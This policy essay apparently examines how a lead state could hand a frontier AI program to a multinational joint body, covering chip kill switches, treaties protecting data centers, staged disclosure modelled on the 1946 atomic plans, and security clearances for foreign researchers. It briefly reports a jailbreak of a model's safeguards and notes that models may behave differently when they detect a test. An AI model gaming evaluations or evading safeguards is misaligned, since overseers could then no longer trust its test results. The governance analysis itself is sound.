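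Washington could attach conditions to chips for allied sites too. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to require approved locations, screened users and audits for data centers overseas. The United States would have a legitimate reason to ask for these conditions because, as Lawfare points out, its regulators have no jurisdiction over data centers abroad. But the conditions would also give the Commerce Department leverage over the half of the project that the founders had put abroad to limit American control.

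Allied staff could also need permission to use the American half from home. A bill that the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026 would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. An official in Berlin who logged in to a project data center in Texas might then need a licence, even though no chip had crossed a border. (Explaining the technology to that official in person could count as a deemed export, which is a separate problem.)

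The Commerce Department can change its rules quickly, as it did with Mythos in June 2026. That order restricted the model rather than the chips, so an allied data center with all the necessary hardware could still have had no right to run the model. The founders would be safer if Congress passed a standing exemption for the joint body. The lead state could still repeal the exemption, but that would take longer than changing a rule.

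### A switch for every founder

Forethought's plan doesn't explain how the founders' kill switches would work. A host state could defeat the obvious design, an "off" command sent over a network, by cutting the cable. Bostrom's signed messages would avoid this problem because the machines would need them to keep running, so cutting the cable would stop the machines. But soldiers who held the building would have time to open the machines and remove the lock, so the lock would have to be part of the chips. Nvidia's location software does much less. It can show which country some of the newest chips are in, but Nvidia stresses that the software can't disable them.

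Inspectors on site would help because they could report a seizure, even though they couldn't stop an army from carrying it out. If the lock took a month to defeat and the inspectors reported the seizure on the first day, the other founders would have a month to respond. During the Cold War, the United States allowed the Soviet Union to buy supercomputers for weather forecasting only if it accepted permanent foreign monitors and handed over data for American intelligence to analyse, according to OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war*.

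#### Before and after a copy escapes

A shutdown switch is most useful while the joint body still has the only copy of the weights. A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If a host state's police broke in, shutting the machines down would clear the readable weights and leave only the encrypted file, which the host couldn't open without enough parts of the split key.

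Once someone has copied the weights, the switch can stop the project's machines but can't stop the copy from running elsewhere. The United States could run it in American companies' many commercial data centers, which would have no such switches. To restrain the United States after a leak, the founders would need switches on most large data centers in the country, including those unrelated to the project. Forethought's plan bans members from training leading models outside the project, but it doesn't require switches on those other data centers.

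The switches could even help a lead state that broke the agreement. As a founder, the United States would presumably have access to the switches at the foreign sites. If it had secretly learned to defeat the locks at home, it could turn off the allied half of the project and keep its own half running. The founders could guard against this by requiring several governments to agree before anyone can stop a site.

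#### If one member misuses it

That rule would also protect the project from a careless or hostile member. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month as it reaches full capacity. At the same revenue per megawatt, shutting down a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $60 million a day. The damage could be much worse if hospitals or armed forces relied on the model. A member might also get what it wanted just by threatening to use the switch.

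Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance per year of misusing its switch or letting someone steal the code, independently of the others. If any one of them can shut the project down, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 17 percent. If three must agree, that chance falls below 0.1 percent. The real risk would be higher because founders can put pressure on one another, but requiring three founders to agree is still much safer than letting one act alone.

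Requiring three members to agree to a shutdown would keep most of the protection against the United States too, which would have to win over six of its eight partners to prevent one. If all nine had to agree, the switch would be useless against any of them. The founders could also let one member pause a site for a day, to allow for a real emergency, and require three to keep it off longer.

#### What NSPM-11 allows

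The switches also seem to conflict with American policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. The memorandum doesn't define either term, but an allied government isn't a commercial entity or an adversary in the ordinary sense, so the text doesn't rule out a British or Japanese switch, though it doesn't endorse one. It mentions allies only in an instruction to work with them on threats from foreign AI.

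It would rule out some versions of the plan. China would presumably count as an adversary, so it couldn't control a switch for a system that American forces relied on. The contractor that built or maintained the locks couldn't have the power to trigger them. The joint body itself might count as a commercial entity if it sold shares to companies and paid out profits, like Forethought's.

The wording is also unclear on whether the government could approve a company's off switch in advance. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after the words about modifying a system. If it also covers disabling a system, as Nguyen and Horowitz read it, the government could consent in the agreement. If it covers only modification, no company could have an off switch, even with the government's consent.

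Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum has no penalty for allied governments. According to a Fudan University summary, the Council on Foreign Relations connects the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that the drafters had suppliers in mind rather than allies.

The president could revise the memorandum, and a statute would override it. The larger obstacle is its purpose, which is to secure a supply chain that nobody can sever in a conflict. The allies might want to use their switch in just such a conflict, if they opposed the war. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may deal with the question. Washington could ask for the armed forces to run their own copies of the model without the switch, but the lead state would then openly have the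 kind of copies that the founders feared it would hide.

The same memorandum orders a plan for new, highly secure government data centers for AI. If any of these might pass to a joint body, leaving room for a shared lock in the design would be easier than fitting one later.

### Treaties that protect a building

The founders could also ask each host state to promise not to enter the data centers. International organisations usually get this promise through a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the country where they have their offices. It makes their premises inviolable, so the host's police and officials can't enter without permission.

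The 1947 agreement for the United Nations headquarters in New York requires American officials to get the Secretary-General's consent before entering. If electricity or water runs short, the American authorities must treat the organisation's needs as equal to those of essential US government agencies. A data center would need such a promise even more than an office does, because the host could stop the machines by cutting off the power, without entering the building.

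The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States sends disputes to arbitration. In 1987, Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN, and the International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the United States had to accept arbitration. The Reagan administration instead asked a court in New York to enforce the closure. The judge refused because Congress hadn't clearly said that it meant to override the agreement, and the administration didn't appeal. The mission stayed open, but under American law a more clearly worded statute could have closed it. Congress could override an agreement protecting a joint body in the United States in the same way.

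Some host governments ignore international courts. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to give the embassy back, but Iran held the last captives until January 1981. The occupiers also pieced together and published documents that the staff had shredded. Embassies have some of the strongest legal protection, so founders shouldn't expect a treaty to keep determined soldiers away from a data center. The founders would need a way to make the weights unreadable within minutes.

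#### Estonia's data embassy

The nearest legal model for a data center is in Luxembourg. Estonia relies on digital records for much of its government, and it wanted copies abroad in case an attack or invasion cut it off from its computers. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep them in a government data center there, an arrangement known as a data embassy. It wasn't clear that ordinary diplomatic law covered a room of servers, so the two countries signed a special treaty. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian area without permission, and they can't search or seize the equipment or the data.

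If Luxembourg broke the treaty, Estonia could protest and take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't physically keep Luxembourg out. Estonia would lose a backup and perhaps some of its citizens' privacy, but it would still have the original records at home. Luxembourg would gain very little and would damage its reputation as a safe place to store data. By contrast, a state that seized a joint body's data center could gain one of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

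#### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that a country whose supplies fail for political reasons can still buy some. It signed an agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015 and received the uranium in 2019. A Kazakh company runs the storage site under Kazakh safety and security rules, but the agency's uranium is legally immune from seizure.

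The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a good precedent for separating ownership from operation. A joint body could own the chips and the model while a local company ran the building. The fuel bank also depends on states other than its host. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency made transit agreements with Russia and China to get fuel in and out. A data center similarly depends on cables and sometimes electricity from neighbouring countries.

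If Kazakhstan took the uranium, the agency could detect the loss by counting the cylinders and would have legal claims, but it would have no force to recover the material. Kazakhstan has little reason to take it. The reserve is 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, and Kazakhstan is already the world's largest producer of natural uranium. It couldn't use the material in a bomb without enriching it much further.

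For its foreign sites, the joint body could look for hosts that, like Luxembourg and Kazakhstan, have a good reputation to lose and little use for what they would be guarding. It couldn't avoid having sites in the lead state, because nearly all the machines would be there at the start.

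## Can secret research findings be shared?

Guards and treaties may keep a host state out of a data center, but they can't stop the staff from sharing what they know. A researcher who understands how the lead state trained its model could explain much of the method to a visitor in an afternoon.

### What a training method is worth

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the recent growth in AI capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training a model. He says Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders usually overestimated this figure. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

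Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the methods improve. They combined results from 38 standard tests into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that the score depends on computing power in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of operations used in training, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, all trained by Meta with the same recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computing to reach a given score.

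At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need about 36 times as much computing as the lead state to train an equally good model. A description of the newer methods could remove much of that disadvantage. But the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which family of models they used to find k.

Some AI progress comes from changes that are easy to describe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks. A rival that heard only that reinforcement learning worked would know where to put its effort.

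Other progress comes from better datasets, which are too large to memorise, although the rules for filtering them might not be. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the split could be different for leading models.

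Many methods also help only in very large training runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A member state with few chips couldn't do much with such a method. The lead state should therefore worry less about an ally using a finding than about the finding reaching a rival with large data centers.

### Whose permission a release needs

In the United States, the agency that classified a secret keeps some control over who else may see it. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, an agency that holds another agency's secrets may pass them to a foreign government if a law, a directive or the president allows it, or if the originating agency consents. An AI program might use secrets from the NSA, the Energy Department and the armed forces, sometimes in the same document. Without an instruction from the president, any of these agencies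 could hold up the release of its secrets.

Releases of classified military information to foreign governments and international organisations must also satisfy the national disclosure policy, while separate rules govern intelligence. An interagency committee administers the policy. Each recipient has a maximum classification level for each category of information, and releasing anything above that level requires an exception. Officials must also find that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, that the United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth, and that they are releasing no more than the purpose requires.

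A joint body would be an awkward recipient because it would have no record of protecting secrets and, at first, no security office for American officials to inspect. Under the policy, until a release has been approved, officials also must not give foreign governments the impression that they will receive the secrets. In a handover, the leaders would promise the secrets when they signed the agreement, so the disclosure review would have to take place during the negotiations.

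The president could speed up most of this by ordering it, but the Atomic Energy Act is harder to get around because it is a statute. It makes information about designing atomic weapons or producing their explosive material Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it as classified. The United States can share weapons information with an ally under a special agreement that must first go before Congress for 60 days. The Act also lets it share a narrower range of information with a regional defense organisation such as NATO. It doesn't provide for giving weapons information to a world body, so Congress would probably have to amend it.

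Most findings about training AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so restrictions on sharing nuclear weapons information needn't stop the whole transfer. The program could keep its nuclear work in separate files from the start. Findings from a company may also be trade secrets, and a federal official who discloses those without legal authority commits a crime. The agreement would have to provide for licensing or buying them.

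### Models that contain secrets

Separating the files won't help if the secrets are in the model. Suppose the lead state trains a model on classified intelligence reports. The 2009 order requires anyone who restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, to carry over its classification. Nobody can identify which of the model's trillion weights hold information from the reports, so officials would probably classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive data it was trained on. A program that expected a handover could avoid this by saving a copy of the model before training it on any secret data, and handing over that copy.

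An AI model may produce secret information even if it has never seen any. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment that the Law Reform Institute ran with an expert on American arms export rules. The testers asked public models from four American developers straightforward questions and didn't try to trick them. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one weapons category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers.

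Export controls exempt information that is already public, but a model can combine scattered public facts into an answer that nobody has published. A Just Security article argues that the controls already apply to such answers and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. The responsible agencies had not issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

The status of nuclear information is also unclear. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided the question. A model could also piece together such information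 without access to classified documents, and no court appears to have ruled on whether its weights would then be Restricted Data. If they were, giving them to a joint body could mean giving foreign governments nuclear weapons information.

Filters on the model's answers would reduce this risk while the lead state ran the machines. They would do much less if the joint body had full possession of the model, because it could remove them. The AI discoveries about encryption in late 2026 raise a similar difficulty, because a lead state could withhold its report of such a discovery and still hand over a model that could make it again. Congress could settle the legal question by authorising the transfer of one named model, but it would first have to decide how much the model could reveal.

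### A test that outsiders can't see

The United States is already building a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the NSA and other agencies until August 1 to develop it. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't define.

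The law firm Ropes & Gray says that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public won't get to comment on the criteria. It also says foreign governments may object if their companies submit models to an American intelligence agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and computer threats could attract attackers.

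There are good reasons to keep such a test secret, since the questions might reveal weaknesses the NSA knows about, and a developer who had the questions could train a model to pass. But a founder deciding whether to veto a release needs to know what the model can do. If Washington reported only that the model had passed, the founder couldn't tell whether the test was difficult, or whether the NSA had set the threshold to suit its own plans. If the founders kept their own secret tests to look for tampering, they could compare those results with Washington's verdict.

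### The plan of 1946

The most detailed plan for handing a secret program to a world body dates from 1946. That January, a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, how to put atomic energy under international control. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium supply and the plants that could make bomb material, and would also do research on atomic explosives. The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

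Acheson's committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project. In its covering letter, it divided the release of American secrets into at least four stages:

| When | Who would receive the information | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| During the negotiations | UN delegates and the national legislatures that had to approve the plan | What they needed to judge whether the plan could work |
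| Once governments had set up the Authority | The Authority | Most of the remaining science |
| When the Authority was ready to run industrial plants | The Authority | Industrial know-how |
| When the Authority was ready to take over research on explosives | The Authority | How to build the bomb |

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year program, though it doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build a bomb that quickly. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested one in August 1949, less than three and a half years after that estimate.

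The consultants wanted to disclose some secrets this early because the UN delegates needed to know enough to "recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". Otherwise the delegates would be negotiating over a program that only the Americans understood. The consultants also warned that releasing too little to the Authority could prevent it from ever becoming operational. They wanted to disclose theory first, and compared what the delegates needed with a list that seven of the project's scientists had drawn up in December 1945. The list divided the secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep until international control worked. The delegates would have needed about a third of the middle group, but nothing from the last.

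The United States could risk sharing its findings because it would keep its plants and bombs for most of the transition. The consultants thought that a rival who had all the theory would still need a major program lasting many years. They also expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. The leading state in AI would have a similar advantage at first, since it would keep most of the chips. But a rival that already had large data centers could use a stolen training method in its next training run, without spending years building factories.

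The AI founders could make a list like the scientists' one, starting with test results and accounts of dangerous failures, then the general ideas behind the training methods, and finally the exact recipes. The lead state could also release recipes after a delay. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, someone using two-year-old methods would need 36 times as much computing power to match the performance of current ones. The joint body could then check how earlier models were made, but it couldn't train a competitive successor until it received the newer methods.

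#### Why the Soviet Union refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as the US delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the gradual disclosure but made everything after the first stage depend on ratification of the treaty. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system worked and there were punishments for violators. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

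The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with roughly the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check that others weren't building them. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent the day of his reply, reports that he also wanted a committee to consider exchanging scientific information, including methods of industrial production.

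Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He had a point, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much in return (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway through and lost little.

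The Americans had equally good reasons to distrust the Soviet plan. Smith (1946), the ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it was meant to distract from inspection. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. In November, Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection. But when the UN commission voted on the American plan at the end of December, ten members were in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the American plan in the Security Council, and it was dead by early 1947.

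A better schedule of disclosures probably wouldn't have saved the talks. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that by mid-1946 the United States was continuing them only for propaganda. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether gradual disclosure works once states have agreed to a handover.

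Each stage of sharing should probably require a concession from both sides. An American plan from December 1945 would have let the process move to a new stage before the previous one was complete. In an AI agreement that included China, the lead state might release a set of findings on the same day that China opened its largest data centers to inspectors. An alliance of democracies would have an easier task, because most of its members have no comparable program to give up.

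### Bohr's case for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy was a large part of the danger. In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating. He expected that if the Soviets discovered the secret later, they would assume the worst and an arms race would follow. In September, the two leaders rejected the idea and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information to the Russians.

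Bohr made the argument publicly six years later in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), writing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". If openness were mutual, a state that opened its laboratories would lose some secrets, but it could also see that nobody else was preparing a surprise. Bohr's proposals were vague about how anyone would verify this or what would happen to existing weapons.

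Bohr's argument seems strongest for facts that frighten other states when they have to guess, such as an AI program's size and what its models can do. It is weaker for a finding that is dangerous in itself. If the program discovered how to break a widely used form of encryption, publishing the method would help criminals before banks and hospitals could replace their systems. Bohr could reasonably answer that other states would also fear a country that kept such a discovery for its own spies. The joint body might tell all its members that the encryption urgently needed replacing and give the method only to the people working on the replacement.

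### Checking a secret without revealing it

The founders may sometimes be able to check a claim about a secret without learning the secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to do this in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments had declared some plutonium surplus to their military needs, and the agency was to verify that it stayed out of weapons. But some of the plutonium was still in forms whose exact shape and composition were secret.

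Engineers designed a device called an information barrier, which enclosed radiation detectors and a computer in a sealed housing. The computer checked properties that both sides had agreed on, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether it held more than a certain amount. It then showed only a green or red light for each property, so the inspectors never saw the measurements.

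Both sides had to trust the device. The host worried that it might record secrets, and the inspectors worried that it might show green regardless of what was inside. They could test it on materials whose composition wasn't secret, and pick one of several identical devices at random to take apart. The three parties produced prototypes and a model agreement, but neither government put the arrangement into use.

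For AI, a sealed computer in the lead state could train two small models with equal computing power, one using a public method and the other using a secret one. The computer would show a green light if the secret method did better by an agreed margin. The founders would learn that the method worked, but not how. They would have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities. Testing a finished model would be less reliable than testing plutonium, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

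Such a device could help a founder that has only a veto and needs to check the lead state's claims. But a joint body that has to train the next model would need researchers who can read the methods.

Libya gave up its secret weapons program in December 2003. It had bought nuclear weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA needed to know what the documents contained but didn't want its inspectors to spread the design, so it assigned the review to inspectors from states that already had nuclear weapons. In January 2004 the documents went to the United States, where they remained under the agency's seal.

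Restricted reading worked well because the readers' own countries already knew how to build a bomb. The founders might not find readers whose countries already know the lead state's best training methods. The foreigners best able to understand these methods would probably work for competing AI developers, and would have the most to gain from learning them. The seal also left other copies unaccounted for. Swiss investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to members of Khan's network, and the Swiss government had the files destroyed.

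A seal could still help with findings that the joint body will need later. At the start of the handover, the lead state could deposit its research records, encrypted with a split key, and the founders could open them one stage at a time. This would make it harder for the lead state to back out halfway through. The lead state might deposit incomplete records, but the founders could discourage this by choosing a few recorded experiments at random and having the sealed computer repeat them.

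Some AI findings already go through restricted review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose which redactions mattered to its conclusions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Founders who relied on a similar review would therefore have to trust the reviewers' judgment on questions where other experts might well disagree.

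## Can foreign nationals be cleared to work on the program?

A joint body would need researchers to read the lead state's methods, and many of them would be foreign nationals. The June 2026 order that cut allies off from Anthropic's newest models also cut off the company's own foreign employees.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could access either model.

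An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

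A joint body would know the nationality of its own staff but would have trouble establishing that of outside users. Some users might not know that they were using a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a customer's foreign employees and contractors could reach one through office software that sends it their requests.

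The two sides disagree about why the government acted. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

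Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak. Their report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, which supports its view that the jailbreak was minor. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive for the limits, a concern that China had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic's tests wouldn't address.

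Anthropic's foreign employees lost access because the order covered every foreign person, and none of these accounts accuses them of wrongdoing. The law professor Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that even a control covering only the model weights could have barred some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. According to a report by The Information, cited by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from leading models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of the June executive order.

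On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for four days the law apparently let Anthropic's foreign staff use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one meant for the public. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government expanded early access to future models. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

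#### The legal basis

The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

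The department had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of software was not an export as long as it involved no transfer of technology or source code. The bill on remote use that the House passed in January 2026 would hardly have been necessary if the department already had the power to regulate it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the second letter explicitly addressed foreign employees. Its exemption included "deemed exports", so the department evidently still believed that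 letting a foreign employee use the model could be an export.

### When explaining something is an export

The rule on deemed exports covers any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and lawyers dispute what counts as one. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights. The department could reply that enough answers would let a rival train an imitation, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreign person object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

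Researchers who handle the weights have a weaker case for not needing a licence than ordinary users do. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, access to the weights is probably a release, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The rule therefore has its strongest legal basis when applied to the foreign staff a joint body would need most. A visiting official who only put questions to the model might not need a licence.

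The definition of a foreign person also includes organisations that aren't incorporated in the United States. A joint body founded by treaty would presumably count as one, so giving it the weights could be an export even if the weights stayed on a server in Texas.

Whether an employer needs a licence to release technology to a foreign national depends on the technology and the person's country. The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era export rule that had put some model weights on the control list, so much of the work on weights may need no licence today, though the Commerce Department can change that for a single company at short notice. Where a licence is needed, each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the department decides.

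The government could easily fix most of this for allies. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, and Lutnick's second letter exempted the foreign staff of a list of organisations at once. A similar letter could name the joint body and its employees, but it would not give them security clearances.

### Clearances for citizens only

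"Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance," according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles vetting for American defence contractors. This rule is stricter than export law for permanent residents. A Canadian with permanent residence in the United States isn't a foreign person under export law and can learn a controlled method without a licence, but still can't get a clearance.

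The regulation for contractors allows an exception, the limited access authorization. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, reserves it for "rare circumstances". A foreigner can qualify only if a specific government contract urgently needs their unique or unusual skills and no American who has a clearance or could get one is readily available. Many leading AI researchers could probably meet the first condition. The second would be harder to argue for a whole staff, since the lead state would already have Americans with clearances who built the system.

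The authorization also goes no higher than Secret, covers a single project and ends when the project does. It excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons secrets, the codes and equipment that protect government communications, and anything that an official hasn't approved for release to the person's country. If the lead state had classified its training methods as Top Secret, it would have to downgrade them before a foreign researcher could read them under the authorization.

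The authorization also excludes classified information that a third government has given the United States, which would cause trouble only in an international project. A Japanese researcher, for example, might lose access to an American finding once German colleagues added their own classified results to it. DCSA allows access if the government that supplied the information consents in writing. The founding governments could all give that consent in the handover agreement, though the regulation itself doesn't mention a consent exception.

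Clearing foreign researchers would also be slow. Before applying, the contractor needs either an official decision that the information can be released to the person's country or an export licence from the State Department. The government must also approve a written plan for controlling what the person can access. Investigators then do a Top Secret-level background check, even though the person can see only Secret material. Non-citizens can't start work on a temporary clearance during the investigation, as Americans often can. If a handover had to happen within weeks, the foreign researchers probably wouldn't be cleared in time.

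#### Taking an ally's word

The same regulation is much less strict about NATO's classified information. A citizen of a member country can see it while working on a NATO contract if their own government certifies that it has cleared them. American officials confirm the certificate with that government but don't repeat the investigation. The United States also used this method, vetting by assurance, for British scientists on the atomic project in 1943.

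The founders of a joint body could agree that the program's findings now belong to that body, as NATO's secrets belong to NATO, and that a clearance issued by any founder is valid for them. Foreign researchers would then need no exception to the American rules. Four of the eight allies in Forethought's plan (Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) are NATO members and already issue clearance certificates for NATO secrets. Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea would need a separate arrangement.

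The United States treats its citizens who work directly for NATO as representing NATO's interests, and lets them see only those American secrets that officials have approved for release to NATO. If the same rule applied to the joint body, an American engineer who moved there would lose access to anything Washington hadn't released to it, possibly including the engineer's own earlier work.

If members accept one another's assurances about their nationals, each also depends on the least careful member's vetting. Britain had cleared Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the atomic project. An American investigation might also have missed him, but the lead state's security officers would certainly cite his case as a reason not to rely on another state's vetting.

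### An employer that foreign governments control

Even with a clearance, a contractor's employee may not see classified information until the government has approved the contractor itself, under a separate section of the same rules in the eCFR. That approval depends partly on whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence.

A company fails the test for foreign control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm its work on a classified contract. The power counts even if it has never been used, and it can come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing the board. Under Forethought's plan, foreign governments would hold kill switches, which would let them harm the company's work by turning off its machines. So the switches that gave the allies real control would also make the company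 ineligible for access to classified information until it took measures to contain that control.

The regulation offers several such measures:

| Arrangement | When it applies | What happens to foreign control | How it would suit a joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Foreigners have a right to board seats but don't control the company | They keep their seats; at least one cleared American joins as an outside director | Fairly well, if the United States kept a majority |
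| Special security agreement | Foreigners effectively own or control the company | They keep a voice on the board but can't hold a majority | Poorly, if the other members were meant to be able to outvote the United States |
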